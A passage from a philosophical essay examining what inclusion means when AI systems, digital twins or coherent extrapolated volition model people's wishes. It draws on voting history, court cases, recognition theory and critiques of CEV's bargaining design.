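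Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues are more explicit about the limits in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, where they write that they don't aim to replace real communities with digital replicas. They suggest building a digital twin of a whole deliberating group to test its rules. In their example, agents representing city residents discuss environmental funding. Each agent has an age, income and education drawn from city statistics, and rules for how likely it is to speak up or change its view when it meets a strong argument. Designers could then test whether random selection would leave out minorities once some people drop out, or whether expert presentations would make participants too deferential. They could check the model against the outcome of an earlier real event.

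That seems a sensible use, because a designer can correct a bad rule when real people arrive. It would be much riskier to use the same model to find out what the public would conclude about a road charge. If a designer has decided how easily each agent changes its mind, the amount of agreement at the end partly reflects her guess. Agents that run on language models don't need such an explicit rule, but they have the problems of other synthetic respondents, which are least reliable on new and local questions. They would also have to predict how people's views would change, which is harder to check than what people think now.

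Some advocates would have simulations take over more of the public's deliberation while still calling them a complement to it. A health official facing a new epidemic could generate a discussion of quarantine rules within minutes, then send a summary to affected communities for comment before deciding. A council that can't afford a citizens' assembly could use a simulated one for advice, but people would have no chance to respond unless the council added that step, for instance by asking hospital night-shift staff which of the simulated arguments about a road charge they accept.

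## How much power inclusion in the model gives a person

A simulated assembly can include a night worker even if no real night worker affects its decisions. "Included" can mean that a person is counted (as in a census), that the outcome depends on a model of her, or that she controls what goes in under her name.

Suppose two nurses on Ana's ward disagree about changing the weekend rota. Ana has the third vote but is asleep. A colleague says that Ana would agree to the change, and the rota changes. Including her changed the outcome, because a tie would have left the old rota in place. But if the colleague would have said the same whatever Ana thought, Ana had no power over the rota.

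*Influence* is the difference between the outcome with a person in the base and the outcome without her. *Control* is the difference that her own choice makes. For person $i$,

$$
\text{influence}_i = \big|\,O(B) - O(B \setminus \{i\})\,\big|, \qquad \text{control}_i = \max_{a,\,a'} \big|\,O(a) - O(a')\,\big|
$$

where $O$ is the chance that the road charge goes ahead, $B$ is the set of people whose real or modelled views determine it, and $a$ and $a'$ are any two things that person $i$ could do. On the ward, Ana's influence was 1 and her control was 0.

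Ana can't use her messages to steer her digital twin unless she knows that it exists and how they affect it. The company behind the twin might reply that she controls it indirectly, since her messages shaped it, but she wrote them to arrange lifts and complain about parking.

### What a ballot lets people do

An ordinary ballot also gives Ana very little influence. If a million other people each voted by tossing a fair coin, the chance of an exact tie for her to break would be about 1 in 1,250. Real electorates usually lean one way, which makes a tie far less likely. As one of about eight billion people, she would also have very little influence on an extrapolated target, and she could have none if the AI used only a statistical estimate of humanity.

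The larger difference is that Ana controls her vote. She can vote yes, vote no or stay at home, and people gain power by making such choices together. For example, 6,000 night workers might intend to vote against the charge when it looks likely to lose by 4,000 votes. They could offer to support it if the city runs a night bus. If the city agrees and they all switch sides, the margin moves by 12,000 votes and the charge wins by 8,000. The city has a reason to negotiate with them because they can still vote either way.

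Abstaining can be a tactic as well. Some countries void a referendum if too few people vote, so opponents can defeat a proposal by staying at home. Under the predicted ballot, a boycott can't lower the turnout, because the twins vote for everyone who stays away. (A ballot may also matter as a mark of respect, whatever its effect on the result.)

An AI pursuing CEV could estimate that night workers would trade their support for a bus, and might provide it without being asked. The workers would then get the benefit of bargaining, but they couldn't hold out for better terms or refuse the deal.

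CEV leaves some room for a person's wishes about which of their desires are included. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI considers whether Fred wants a particular desire included before it considers what his volition would choose, so if Fred were ashamed of his hatred, it could be left out. But the AI uses its model of Fred to work out what he wants included, and Fred himself has no direct say.

### When some wishes count for more

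Inclusion needn't be equal. The essay's rule that a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent gives no formula, but invented weights show how it could work. If each wish in the smaller group has a weight of 0.9 and each wish in the larger group has a weight of 0.1, then for every 100 people the totals are

$$
10 \times 0.9 = 9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 60 \times 0.1 = 6.
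$$

The smaller group prevails, and each of its members counts for nine times as much as a member of the larger one.

Weighting preferences by strength can protect minorities. Arbital gives the example of animal-rights activists, who shouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with such a powerful AI, so a small group with strong objections should be able to prevent it. An ordinary referendum ignores strength of feeling, so a resident who slightly prefers the charge cancels out a nurse who can barely afford it.

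But a wish can be muddled because the person sees both sides, as Ana may. A neighbour who has never thought about the fumes or the cost could have a much clearer wish. The rule would then give Ana less weight partly because she understands what the decision would cost other people.

A minority also could not rely on the rule, because later in the same essay Yudkowsky moves it out of the starting design and treats it as a possible feature of a world that people might choose to live in. He worries that if every change required a compromise, humanity would find it too hard to escape the programmers' first attempt. He would therefore allow a strong enough win to rewrite the starting rules entirely, which makes it easier to correct a bad rule but also easier to remove one that protects a minority.

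Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to care about fairness once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since that would not harm the majority. They might also disenfranchise the 20 per cent, or ensure that they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he understood it at the time.

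The process itself could therefore remove a person from the extrapolation base. The obvious remedy is to give everyone rights that no majority can remove. Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaced the first design would include a bill of rights, but he refuses to write one. He says that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and that choosing them for everybody would amount to taking over the world. The Last Judge could still reject the whole outcome before launch.

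His worry about mistakes is reasonable, since a programmer's error could last for ever. But leaving rights out is also a choice, and it puts most of the risk on people who turn out to be in the minority. People who live under a constitution know which protections they have, even if it contains some bad rights, while someone in the extrapolation base would have to wait for the result to find out.

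### Having no special say over one's own treatment

One version of CEV settles disagreements by bargaining. It borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for handling uncertainty about which moral theory is right, in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament. In the CEV version, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must act as if the vote were a lottery in which an option with 1 per cent of the votes had a 1 per cent chance of winning. Without this rule, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

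*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a serious flaw in this arrangement, assuming that every delegate represents its person perfectly. In the paper's example, a few fanatics sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. The other delegates have to treat those few votes as a real chance of the worst punishment imaginable, so they agree to a lesser punishment, which could still be horrific, in return for the fanatics giving up the worst one.

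In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky supplies numbers for a similar case. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else. For the other 99 per cent, a good future is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. If a lottery picked one person to decide everything, the expected value for someone in the majority would be

$$
0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.
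$$

The majority would do slightly better by accepting a future worth nothing to them than by facing the lottery, so the 1 per cent could demand all resources in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees with Cederborg that this is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

Cederborg thinks the lottery is only part of the problem. In his example, an AI takes into account other people's wishes about what should happen to an ordinary person called Steve. Steve's say over whether it should do so is one among billions, the same as his say over anything else. Cederborg argues that this is true of any AI that does what a group wants, including one that follows a simple majority.

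In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one commenter doubts that anybody would still want eternal torture after thinking it through, and expects true fanatics to be too rare to matter. Another says that a well-designed CEV shouldn't reward people for trying to inflict harm. Cederborg replies that in the bargaining version, whoever is most determined to hurt others gains the most, whichever group the AI starts from. Someone who wanted others punished but would accept extra resources instead could get a bonus that grew with the amount of harm he wanted.

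The commenters may well be right that the worst outcome is unlikely, so Steve may not need special protection, but they don't show that he has any. Elected governments also make laws about people who each have one vote among millions, but many of these governments limit what a majority may do to anyone. Yudkowsky declined to put such limits into CEV's starting design.

Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore any wish about Steve unless the wish expresses concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. This would remove the fanatics' threat, but it is hard to say which wishes are about a particular person. If a wish that drivers should pay to enter the city counts as a wish about Ana, she can block any part of it that isn't meant for her own good, and so can every other driver. If it doesn't count, someone who hates drivers could get around the rule by wishing for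 harsh laws on driving. The exception for well-being also admits wishes to overrule Ana for her own good. And if "would approve" refers to an idealised Ana, the actual Ana still has no control.

Cederborg accepts that it will often be unclear whether a design gives people enough say over such wishes, and he calls giving them that say necessary but far from sufficient. He also points out that the flaw in the bargaining version went unnoticed for years.

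Other ways of combining wishes can favour particular people too. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers an AI that rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance, then chooses the outcome with the highest total. Rescaling stops people from gaining influence by caring more about everything, but it can favour those who care about only a few outcomes. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes and two people. The first likes 50 of the outcomes and is indifferent to the rest, while the second cares about one and is indifferent to the other 99. If preferences are rescaled to a variance of 1, the gap between a liked and an unliked outcome is 2 points for the first person and about 10 for the second. The second person's preference for that one outcome therefore counts about five times as much as the first person's preference for any outcome they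 like, but the second person has no say in the choice among the other 99.

### The three-fifths clause

Since its first census, the United States has counted people who could not vote. The Constitution of 1787 gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its population, counting three-fifths of its enslaved people. From 1793, each state had one member for every 33,000 people counted this way, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation* (2021). At that rate, a state gained one seat for every 55,000 people enslaved there.

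Rosin (2018) gives the figures for New York in *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*. The state needed 330,000 people for a tenth seat, and it had 318,796 free inhabitants and 21,324 enslaved ones. Adding three-fifths of the enslaved people brought the count to about 331,590, and New York got the seat. As a group, the enslaved people added one seat in Congress and one electoral vote, but they had no control over either.

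Most of the benefit of the three-fifths clause went to the South. In the first Congress, southern states held 30 seats, or 46 per cent of the House. According to *A Compact for the Good of America?*, published by the African American Intellectual History Society (AAIHS), that was 12 more than they would have had without the clause. AAIHS also reports that by the eve of the Civil War, an individual southern vote was nearly twice as powerful as a northern one.

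Counting enslaved people in full would have given their enslavers more power, though people often describe the three-fifths clause as an insult because it counted an enslaved person as less than a whole one. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution calculates that a full count would have added six southern seats in 1793, three of them in Virginia. For the 1820s, Marquette University Law School's *What Difference Did the Constitution’s Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* (2013) puts the difference at 10 or 11 seats. Enslaved people would have been better off if the census had left them out. John Quincy Adams, a future president, complained in his diary in 1820 that they were "persons not to be represented themselves", while their masters had almost a double share of representation.

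It is harder to tell whether the extra seats decided a presidential election. Many historians have argued that the three-fifths clause gave Thomas Jefferson his 1800 victory over John Adams, by 73 electoral votes to 65. Rosin replies that these historians remove enslaved people from the count but change nothing else. A convention that had refused to count enslaved people would probably have chosen a different number of people per seat. Adams wins in some of the versions Rosin works through, but with 28,000 people per seat Jefferson still wins by 71 to 70. Rosin thinks there is a better case that John Quincy Adams, who deplored the clause, owed his presidency to it.

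The same difficulty affects any measure of influence. Removing Ana's whole district from an extrapolation base might also change how the designers combined everyone else's wishes, so the size of the district's influence would depend on what they held fixed.

The end of slavery briefly threatened to make the problem worse, because freed people would count in full even where their states kept them from voting. Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Evenwel et al. v. Abbott* (2016) cites a calculation by the congressman Thaddeus Stevens that this would give the South 13 more votes in the House. The Fourteenth Amendment therefore required Congress to reduce the representation of any state that wrongly denied men the vote. Congress never imposed this penalty during the long period when states widely did so.

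The comparison with AI is limited because a census counts people without considering their wishes, while CEV is meant to follow the wishes of everyone it includes. Slaveholders could use the seats they gained from counting enslaved people against those same people, but an accurate model of enslaved people's wishes would have counted strongly against slavery. The clause therefore shows that adding people to a count, or giving them more weight in it, can increase somebody else's power, but it doesn't show that inclusion in CEV would harm anyone.

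Predicted ballots could shift a vote without anyone intending it. If 400,000 people in a city don't vote, the company that runs their digital twins supplies 400,000 ballots. A software update that switched 3 per cent of the twins from no to yes would move 12,000 ballots and change the margin by 24,000, though none of those people had changed their minds.

### Counting people who don't vote

*Evenwel* concerned a much more defensible way of counting non-voters. Texas had drawn its state senate districts to contain roughly equal numbers of people, and the largest and smallest differed by about 8 per cent of the average. The gap in eligible voters was more than 40 per cent. Two voters from districts with many eligible voters sued, arguing that their votes counted for less than other people's.

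If two districts each have 900,000 residents, but one has 600,000 eligible voters and the other 400,000, a vote in the second district has one and a half times the weight of a vote in the first. That extra weight goes to the second district's voters, not to the children and non-citizens counted in its population.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that states may draw districts by total population. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the Court that representatives serve all residents, including those who can't vote. Children have a stake in schools, for example, and any resident may need help with public benefits. Equalising total population means that each representative receives requests and suggestions from the same number of people. The Court didn't decide whether a state could equalise the number of eligible voters instead.

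Alito agreed with the result but objected to the history behind this reasoning. He wrote that the slave states had wanted seats for power, not because they thought representatives should serve everyone. Ginsburg accepted that politics had played a part, both in 1787 and after the Civil War, but thought the principle had also mattered.

Even if Alito is right about the history, the Court's reason for counting non-voters is a good one today. A ministry could use it to defend including residents who never vote in a synthetic sample, since the charge would affect them too. But the ruling is about how many people each representative should serve. It doesn't treat non-voters as having voted, and the service it describes depends partly on what they ask for. A father who isn't a citizen can write to his state senator about his daughter's school, but nobody in the city can send a request through the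 ministry's 2,000 synthetic respondents.

The father still has little power. The plaintiffs pointed out that residents have no constitutional right to equal access to their representatives, and the Court replied only that a state has an interest in making access easier. He can ask the senator for help, but he can't vote against her if she ignores him.

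## What standing and recognition inclusion gives a person

A resident without a vote may still live under laws that suit him, and so may someone whom an AI has modelled. Suppose Ana has a perfect digital twin. It casts exactly the ballot she would have cast, everyone knows this, and a road charge comes in with the exemption for night workers that she wanted. She can't complain that the model got her wrong or that the result is bad. She might still object to how other people treated her, since they used the model when they could have asked her.

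### The vote as a mark of standing

People who fight for the vote often want recognition as well as influence. In *American Citizenship*, Shklar (1989) traced American arguments about who should vote from colonial times onwards and found that those left out felt dishonoured as well as powerless. They wanted civic standing, a recognised place among equals.

James Otis, a colonist who wrote against the British Parliament in 1764, wanted both influence and standing. He complained that Parliament neglected the colonists' interests and that colonists counted for less than other Englishmen because they had no voice there. He seemed content with a system that represented Englishmen very unequally, but being outside it altogether demeaned him. A perfect model of the colonists' interests would have remedied the neglect but not their lower standing.

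People who wanted to abolish Massachusetts's property test for voting admitted that having the vote changed little. But they said men without property still badly wanted it, because lacking it put them in the position of Virginia's slaves. After the Civil War, Frederick Douglass, a former slave, said that lacking a vote would be no disgrace under a monarchy, where everyone else lacked one too, but that in a country with universal suffrage it branded Black men as inferior.

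Shklar thinks the vote brought few other benefits to the people who gained it. Poll taxes, literacy tests and other obstacles soon kept Black southerners from using it. She calls the first time women voted nationally "the biggest nonevent in our electoral history", though gaining the vote did remove a stigma from them.

This kind of stigma depends on comparison with others. If the authority used twins only for night workers, because it thought them too tired to follow politics, Ana would have a serious complaint even if every twin were perfect. If twins vote for everybody who stays at home, the policy doesn't single anyone out. CEV also treats everyone alike, so it may be closer to Douglass's monarchy than to his America. Shklar's account therefore supports a weaker objection to CEV than a critic might hope.

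Douglass also had an argument that doesn't depend on comparison. He said that withholding the vote from people declares them unable to judge public measures, and that people form their idea of what they can do largely from what others expect of them. A government that always preferred citizens' idealised selves would be declaring everyone unable to judge public measures.

### An equal say

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people disagree about justice in good faith. He thinks majority voting respects them because it gives each person's opinion equal weight and doesn't require anyone to pretend the disagreement has gone away. If Ana loses a referendum on the road charge, the winners have to accept that she still thinks they are wrong.

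Perfect twins would keep the weights equal. CEV has more trouble with Waldron's argument, because it looks for agreement among idealised people. If Ana thinks the charge is unfair to low earners and the AI counts her idealised self as a supporter, it has used her actual opinion to arrive at a different one. CEV leaves matters open when idealised people disagree, but Waldron is concerned with disagreements between actual people.

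Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) is about a different complaint, being beneath another person. A servant with a kind master may get everything she wants and still have reason to object, because he has power over her that she doesn't have over him. Part of Kolodny's defense of democracy is that an equal opportunity to influence political decisions keeps any citizen from being superior to the rest in this way.

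The engineers who maintain the twins could change Ana's ballot, but she couldn't change theirs. William Thompson and Anna Wheeler worried that men might stop serving women's interests, but Kolodny's complaint applies even if the engineers would never change Ana's ballot, because she would still depend on their good conduct.

The objection to being beneath someone applies less clearly to CEV after launch. The programmers have given up control by then, so if the AI is only a mechanism, Ana is beneath no one. If the AI is itself someone, everybody is beneath it. Even if the AI is only a mechanism, a critic could still object to the power the programmers had when they chose the starting rules.

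### Recognition, and taking part as a peer

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people work out who they are partly in dialogue with others, so a demeaning picture of a group can harm its members. The German philosopher Axel Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition that people receive: care from family and friends, respect as holders of rights, and esteem for what they contribute.

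A good model could help with some of this. Officials who pictured the typical driver as an office worker too lazy to take the train might learn from it that some drivers are nurses and porters who finish work at four in the morning. If the minister then praised night workers in a speech, Ana might well feel that the city finally valued her work, which is esteem in Honneth's sense. Respect is harder to get from a model. It means others treat her as someone who can judge for herself and make claims, and she can't experience that through a model she has never heard of.

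Nancy Fraser thinks recognition theories rely too much on how people feel about themselves. Her test is whether social arrangements let everyone take part as a peer. Poverty can prevent this, and so can customs that give some people lower status. In work from 2005 onwards she added a political obstacle, misrepresentation. It includes bad rules for reaching decisions and *misframing*, where the boundary of a political community leaves out people its decisions affect.

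CEV does unusually well on misframing. A farmer whose land floods because of other countries' emissions has no vote in those countries, but he is included in the extrapolation base. He still doesn't take part as a peer, though, because the AI takes part on everyone's behalf.

Fraser's test also suggests a different remedy for Ana. Suppose the ministry holds its public meetings at two in the afternoon, when she is asleep. Sending a perfect twin would get her opinion into the minutes, but the meeting time would still keep her from taking part. The ministry could move the meeting or pay people to attend. An instructed agent might also help, if Ana briefed it before her shift and could answer the other participants afterwards.

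### Telling people something and having it read off

Someone can learn that Ana worked last night because she tells them, or because they see her asleep on the bus. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig calls people informants when they tell others something. A source of information is anything others can learn from, which includes the rings of a tree and Ana asleep on the bus.

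In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker uses the distinction between learning about people by observing them and learning from what they tell us to explain one way of wronging them. Noticing that someone is asleep is harmless. But a doctor who ignores what a patient says about her pain and only reads her charts treats her as a thing to learn from, not as someone who knows something. Fricker objects to confining people to that role, not to observing them.

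A twin built from old messages makes Ana a source, because the company infers her opinion of the road charge from remarks she made about parking. In the synthetic sample she isn't even a source, because nobody has consulted her data. With the instructed agent she is an informant, because it interviews her and she decides what to tell it.

CEV goes furthest in treating Ana as a source of information rather than an informant. Craig argues that a person who lacks a belief can't be an informant about it, however much others could work out from her. The same seems true of wishes. The actual Ana doesn't have the wish that the AI attributes to her idealised self, so she couldn't report it even if someone asked.

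Opinion surveys also attribute views to people that they never stated. A respondent can refuse to answer, say that it depends, or lie, and the pollster takes her word for what she thinks. But she has little control over the questions or over what analysts conclude when they combine her answers with other people's. They may conclude, for example, that opponents of a city charge distrust the mayor, even though no respondent said so. A defender of modelling can fairly say that it differs from a survey in degree, but the difference is large because a survey respondent knows that someone has asked for her views.

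In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about research and product design. They reviewed sixteen papers and commercial products that proposed replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned greater data diversity, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that better technology might overcome practical problems such as invented answers, but their main objections would remain.

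Agnew and colleagues take inclusion to mean sharing power with participants, who can normally withhold data, drop out, complain or resist. Participants can also report a study they think is unethical to a regulator or a newspaper, which a simulated participant won't do. Agnew and colleagues therefore find it perverse to propose adding "diversity" by simulating marginalised groups, whom researchers have often excluded or exploited. They want someone to ask a community whether it would prefer to give up its role.

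Agnew and colleagues also object that a researcher can't understand a simulated participant's answer the way she understands a person's. When a person chooses 2 on a seven-point scale, she assumes the choice means roughly what it would mean if she had made it herself. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien wandering into the laboratory and nudging the mouse until the computer records a 2. She then has a number but no reason to think it expresses a preference. They think a simulated participant leaves her in a similar position.

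This objection is stronger against today's models than against a perfect AI twin of Ana, because people would know that the twin's answers matched hers. The objection about power doesn't weaken as models improve. Ana can leave a focus group halfway through, but she wouldn't have that choice with a twin, even one that predicted she would leave.

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024), 19 qualitative researchers repeated interviews from their own past studies with a language model playing the participant. At first they were surprised at how familiar the stories sounded, but after several exchanges they found the answers thin. They also worried that the method removed participants' consent and agency. Newer models might give richer answers, but the people they imitate would still not have agreed to the interview.

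### Claims that someone has to answer

Suppose a man in a lift is standing on Ana's foot. She can tell him that it hurts, which is a reason to move that any bystander could also point out. She can also demand that he get off because it is her foot, and he then owes her a response. Stephen Darwall uses an example like this in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) to show that respecting people includes accepting their authority to make demands, as well as caring about their welfare.

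An official could use a perfect model of Ana to learn every way the charge is bad for her. The model would work like a sensor in her shoe that lit up when someone stood on her foot. The sensor would be useful, and a man who stepped off her foot when it lit up would do nothing wrong. But he would wrong her if he kept watching it while she was speaking to him.

Authority over a claim includes the power to give it up. Ana might decide to give up the exemption for night workers because a colleague's child has asthma. Her twin could predict this, but if officials withdrew the exemption because of the prediction, they would be making a decision that was hers to make.

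It may also matter who answers an objection. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that a defendant could have reason to want a human judge even if a machine's sentences were just as good. A human judge can take responsibility for the sentence and is a fellow citizen who lives under the same law. Similarly, an official who rejects Ana's objection to the charge can be ashamed of a bad argument and apologise for it, and may have to pay the charge himself.

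Many replies from human officials are worthless. If Ana writes to the ministry and an AI immediately explains why her car doesn't qualify for a discount, it has treated her better than a clerk who sends a form letter six weeks later. But she needs a human to reconsider the rule and answer for the decision, because the AI can't do either. A ministry could use AI for most letters and still have a responsible official read the ones that dispute the policy.

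### Parts of democracy that people should not automate

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, assess projects that use language models to summarise opinions, find agreement, represent voters and run discussions. They count three democratic goods as valuable in themselves: voting affirms citizens' equal standing, voting lets citizens authorise and control those who hold power, and political life gives them a chance to exercise civic virtue. They also consider democracy useful because it helps losers accept defeat, lets people change one another's minds, and pools what they know.

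Lazar and Manuali set aside the problem of inaccurate predictions, accept that AI representatives could probably follow voters' preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and think the experiment is worth running. They still conclude that AI representatives seem a bad idea and that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions.

One reason is that people don't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. Another is that the projects Lazar and Manuali reviewed collect people's preferences once and then treat them as fixed. Developers could solve that by updating the agents, but Lazar and Manuali also value what happens between people who argue face to face. Suppose Ana would come to support the charge if she spent an evening with a father whose daughter has asthma. A perfect twin would predict this and vote for the charge. But Ana and the father would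 never have met, so he wouldn't have heard about her shifts, and neither would have had a reason to compromise.

They also doubt that people on the losing side would accept a result they can't check. Anyone can understand a majority vote and watch the count, whereas an outcome that depends on a language model is opaque. This objection is much weaker if everyone knows that the twins are perfect, but it is hard to see how the public could learn this.

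Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* puts more weight on how politics changes the people who take part. It contrasts a view of the citizen as an "information source", whose preferences a government collects, with the older idea that governing together shapes citizens. Athens chose its executive council by lot, so that most male citizens served a year on it, even though a few administrators would have made decisions faster. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville valued juries for teaching people responsibility, although he thought judges were faster and made fewer legal mistakes.

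Shklar gives a good reason for caution about this ideal. Excluded Americans, she argues, rarely asked for a life of political activity. They wanted the same vote as everyone else, to protect their interests and to show that they belonged. The Athenian version also depended on leisure that other people's work provided. The Cosmos Institute acknowledges that only about 30,000 of the 250,000 to 300,000 people under Athens's authority were full citizens. Ana might reasonably prefer sleeping to attending a committee meeting. Participation can be valuable in itself without being a duty for everybody, and the argument against automation requires only that she keep a real opportunity to take part.

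Lazar and Manuali do want AI to support that opportunity. They suggest using it to translate or simplify official information and to improve what people see online. An AI that explained the charge to Ana in ten minutes, or found other night workers for her to talk to, would make it easier for her to act for herself.

### Why leaving someone out would be an insult

Suppose the developers of an AI that pursues coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) publish the list of people whose volitions it extrapolates, and it includes everyone alive except nurses. Leaving nurses out would probably not change the result, since billions of other people are included, but they would still have every right to be furious. Being included must therefore be worth something to them apart from any influence it gives them. Yudkowsky felt some of this himself, since he wanted his own choices to play a part for the "sense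 of meaning and participation" this would bring.

Officials can also show more concern for a person by modelling her than by counting her vote. A ballot on the charge records a yes or a no. An official who studied a good model of Ana would know that she worries about air pollution and needs a night bus. If he did this for every resident, and gave nobody's interests less attention because they were poor or unpopular, he would be treating residents as equals in an important way. Modelling can sometimes spare people distress, too. For example, a survivor of violence may be glad that researchers tested their questions on a simulation before coming to her.

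The vote became a mark of standing through a particular history, and people might one day see having a twin the same way. If every adult had a twin, knew about it, and could switch it off, then refusing someone a twin might dishonour them much as refusing them a ballot does now. Shklar's account allows for this, but Darwall's fits it less well, because Ana's twin can't make a demand for her that she hasn't made, however highly people regard twins.

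Some people can be included only through a proxy. Infants can't answer a questionnaire about AI. Neither can an uncontacted people, and contacting them could bring diseases that kill them. A ban on acting on anyone's modelled interests would exclude both groups, which seems worse than an imperfect attempt to include them.

### Guardians who vote

The hardest case for critics of proxies is an adult who will never be able to vote. Leo, a hypothetical 30-year-old, enjoys music and company but has a cognitive disability so severe that he can't form a view about an election. In 2009 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed that guardians should vote on behalf of citizens like Leo and in their interests, as guardians already manage property and contracts. Without this, she argued, such citizens "do not count". She also pointed out that democracies let people vote who know nothing about the candidates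 or defer to others, and she doubted that anyone could justify excluding citizens like Leo without excluding those voters too.

Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, reply that the reason for excluding someone like Leo is that he can't vote at all, not that he would vote badly. His mother can vote in his interest, but a vote is a decision based on a judgement, and the judgement would be hers. The right to vote also includes the right to vote foolishly or stay at home. A guardian with a duty to protect Leo couldn't responsibly use that part of the right for him.

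Nussbaum extends her proposal to jury service, where the problem is plainer. She accepts that the guardian would use her own judgement and that bringing the disabled person into the jury room would be pointless. She cares that the person's name is in the pool, which she thinks gives him an equal chance to perform this civic function. Wasserman and McMahan answer that he would have an equal chance of receiving a summons, but no chance of serving. They think it would be more respectful to excuse him than to go through a charade.

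Wasserman and McMahan also question whether Nussbaum is consistent. A 12-year-old understands far more about politics than Leo does, yet no society gives children proxy votes, and few people think this denies their dignity. The fact that children will vote later doesn't justify treating them differently, since nobody would accept making 30-year-olds wait until they were 50. Nussbaum could reply that children should have proxies too. Wasserman and McMahan concede that a universal practice can still be unjust, but see no reason to think this one insults children.

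As a compromise, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would also give people like Leo trustees to represent their interests, but would call this a replacement for the right to vote rather than a way of exercising it. They accept that the exclusion may carry some stigma because they think this arrangement protects Leo better than a right he can't use.

That seems the more honest description, though Nussbaum is right that a society could get into the habit of forgetting Leo. A ballot in his name would make candidates care about his mother's second vote, and it might remind her neighbours that he is one of them. These are good reasons to consider the proposal, although they don't make him a voter.

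Few people are in Leo's position. *Supported Voting* (2021) sorts people with cognitive impairments by how the impairment affects voting, and only stigma or a lack of adjustments stops some of them from voting. Someone who reads with difficulty may need pictures on the ballot paper, and someone with severe anxiety may need a quiet room. If a state gave them guardians or digital twins instead, it would take away a choice they could have made.

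CEV includes people like Leo, but it is unclear what the AI should extrapolate from them. Yudkowsky raises this problem for infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. An infant's mind contains no plan to become an ordinary adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's wishes might turn it into a "super-infant". He would rather let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide what help such people should get. This is probably safer for them, but the people who depend most on the AI's model of their interests would also depend most on what others want for them.

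### Consideration and co-authorship

When a family plans a holiday, the parents allow for the toddler's naps and ask the teenager where she would like to go. Both children get consideration, but only the teenager helps make the plan. If her parents guessed her preferences perfectly and booked the trip without asking, she could enjoy every day and still feel that they had treated her like the toddler.

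Leo has a claim to consideration. The people who decide about the road charge should find out how it would affect him and give his interests the same weight as anyone else's. An AI could help them do that. Ana has the same claim. Because she can judge for herself, she also has a claim to be a co-author of the decision. This means that something she does, such as voting, speaking or deliberately staying at home, is part of how the city decides, and others treat it as her act.

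If Ana votes against the charge and loses, she is still a co-author of a decision she dislikes, as a juror may be after arguing for the other verdict. Co-authorship also requires little influence, though critics usually object that a share of one in a million isn't worth having. If influence were all that mattered, a perfect twin's vote would serve her just as well. But the other voters can't learn from the twin's ballot what Ana has decided, because she hasn't decided anything.

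She can also use a model without giving up her part in deciding. If she tells her instructed agent to vote against any charge that lacks an exemption for night workers, the agent carries out her decision. Yudkowsky also wanted to leave such decisions to people. He wrote that he needed to make his own so that he could one day "grow up and vote".

### If the simulation is a person

A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky describes the ideal that CEV approximates as giving a mind new knowledge, letting it think for a year, and seeing what opinions it holds after growing up for fifty years. If the AI did this by running a conscious simulation, it would create a person who lived for fifty years so that the AI could learn what Ana would want. Repeating the simulation with the evidence in a hundred different orders would create a hundred such people.

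Yudkowsky hoped to avoid creating conscious simulations of people. He pointed out that people can imagine how a friend would react without creating another friend in their heads, and he thought an AI could make many predictions in a similar way. But forbidding conscious simulations might make the AI's predictions about individuals less accurate, even if it could still estimate what humanity as a whole would want. He also worried that the ban could bias the extrapolation or keep it from starting, and that it might even prevent the AI from working out what people would think about which simulations are conscious. In 2004 he had no solution and suggested asking him again in a year.

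Philosophers disagree about whether any software could be conscious. If a simulated Ana were conscious, she would have claims of her own, possibly including a claim to a vote. It could be wrong to make her relive a bad year on the ward to see how it changed her politics, or to delete her once she had answered.

None of this would add to the standing of the Ana who drives to work. The simulation would be a different person, even though it remembers her childhood and cares about the same people. Once both exist, each can learn things the other doesn't know, and they can disagree. A promise one makes tomorrow wouldn't bind the other. Identical twin sisters may agree about everything, but each still needs her own ballot. If the electoral authority counted the simulation's vote, it would be giving a vote to one more person, and Ana would still not have voted.
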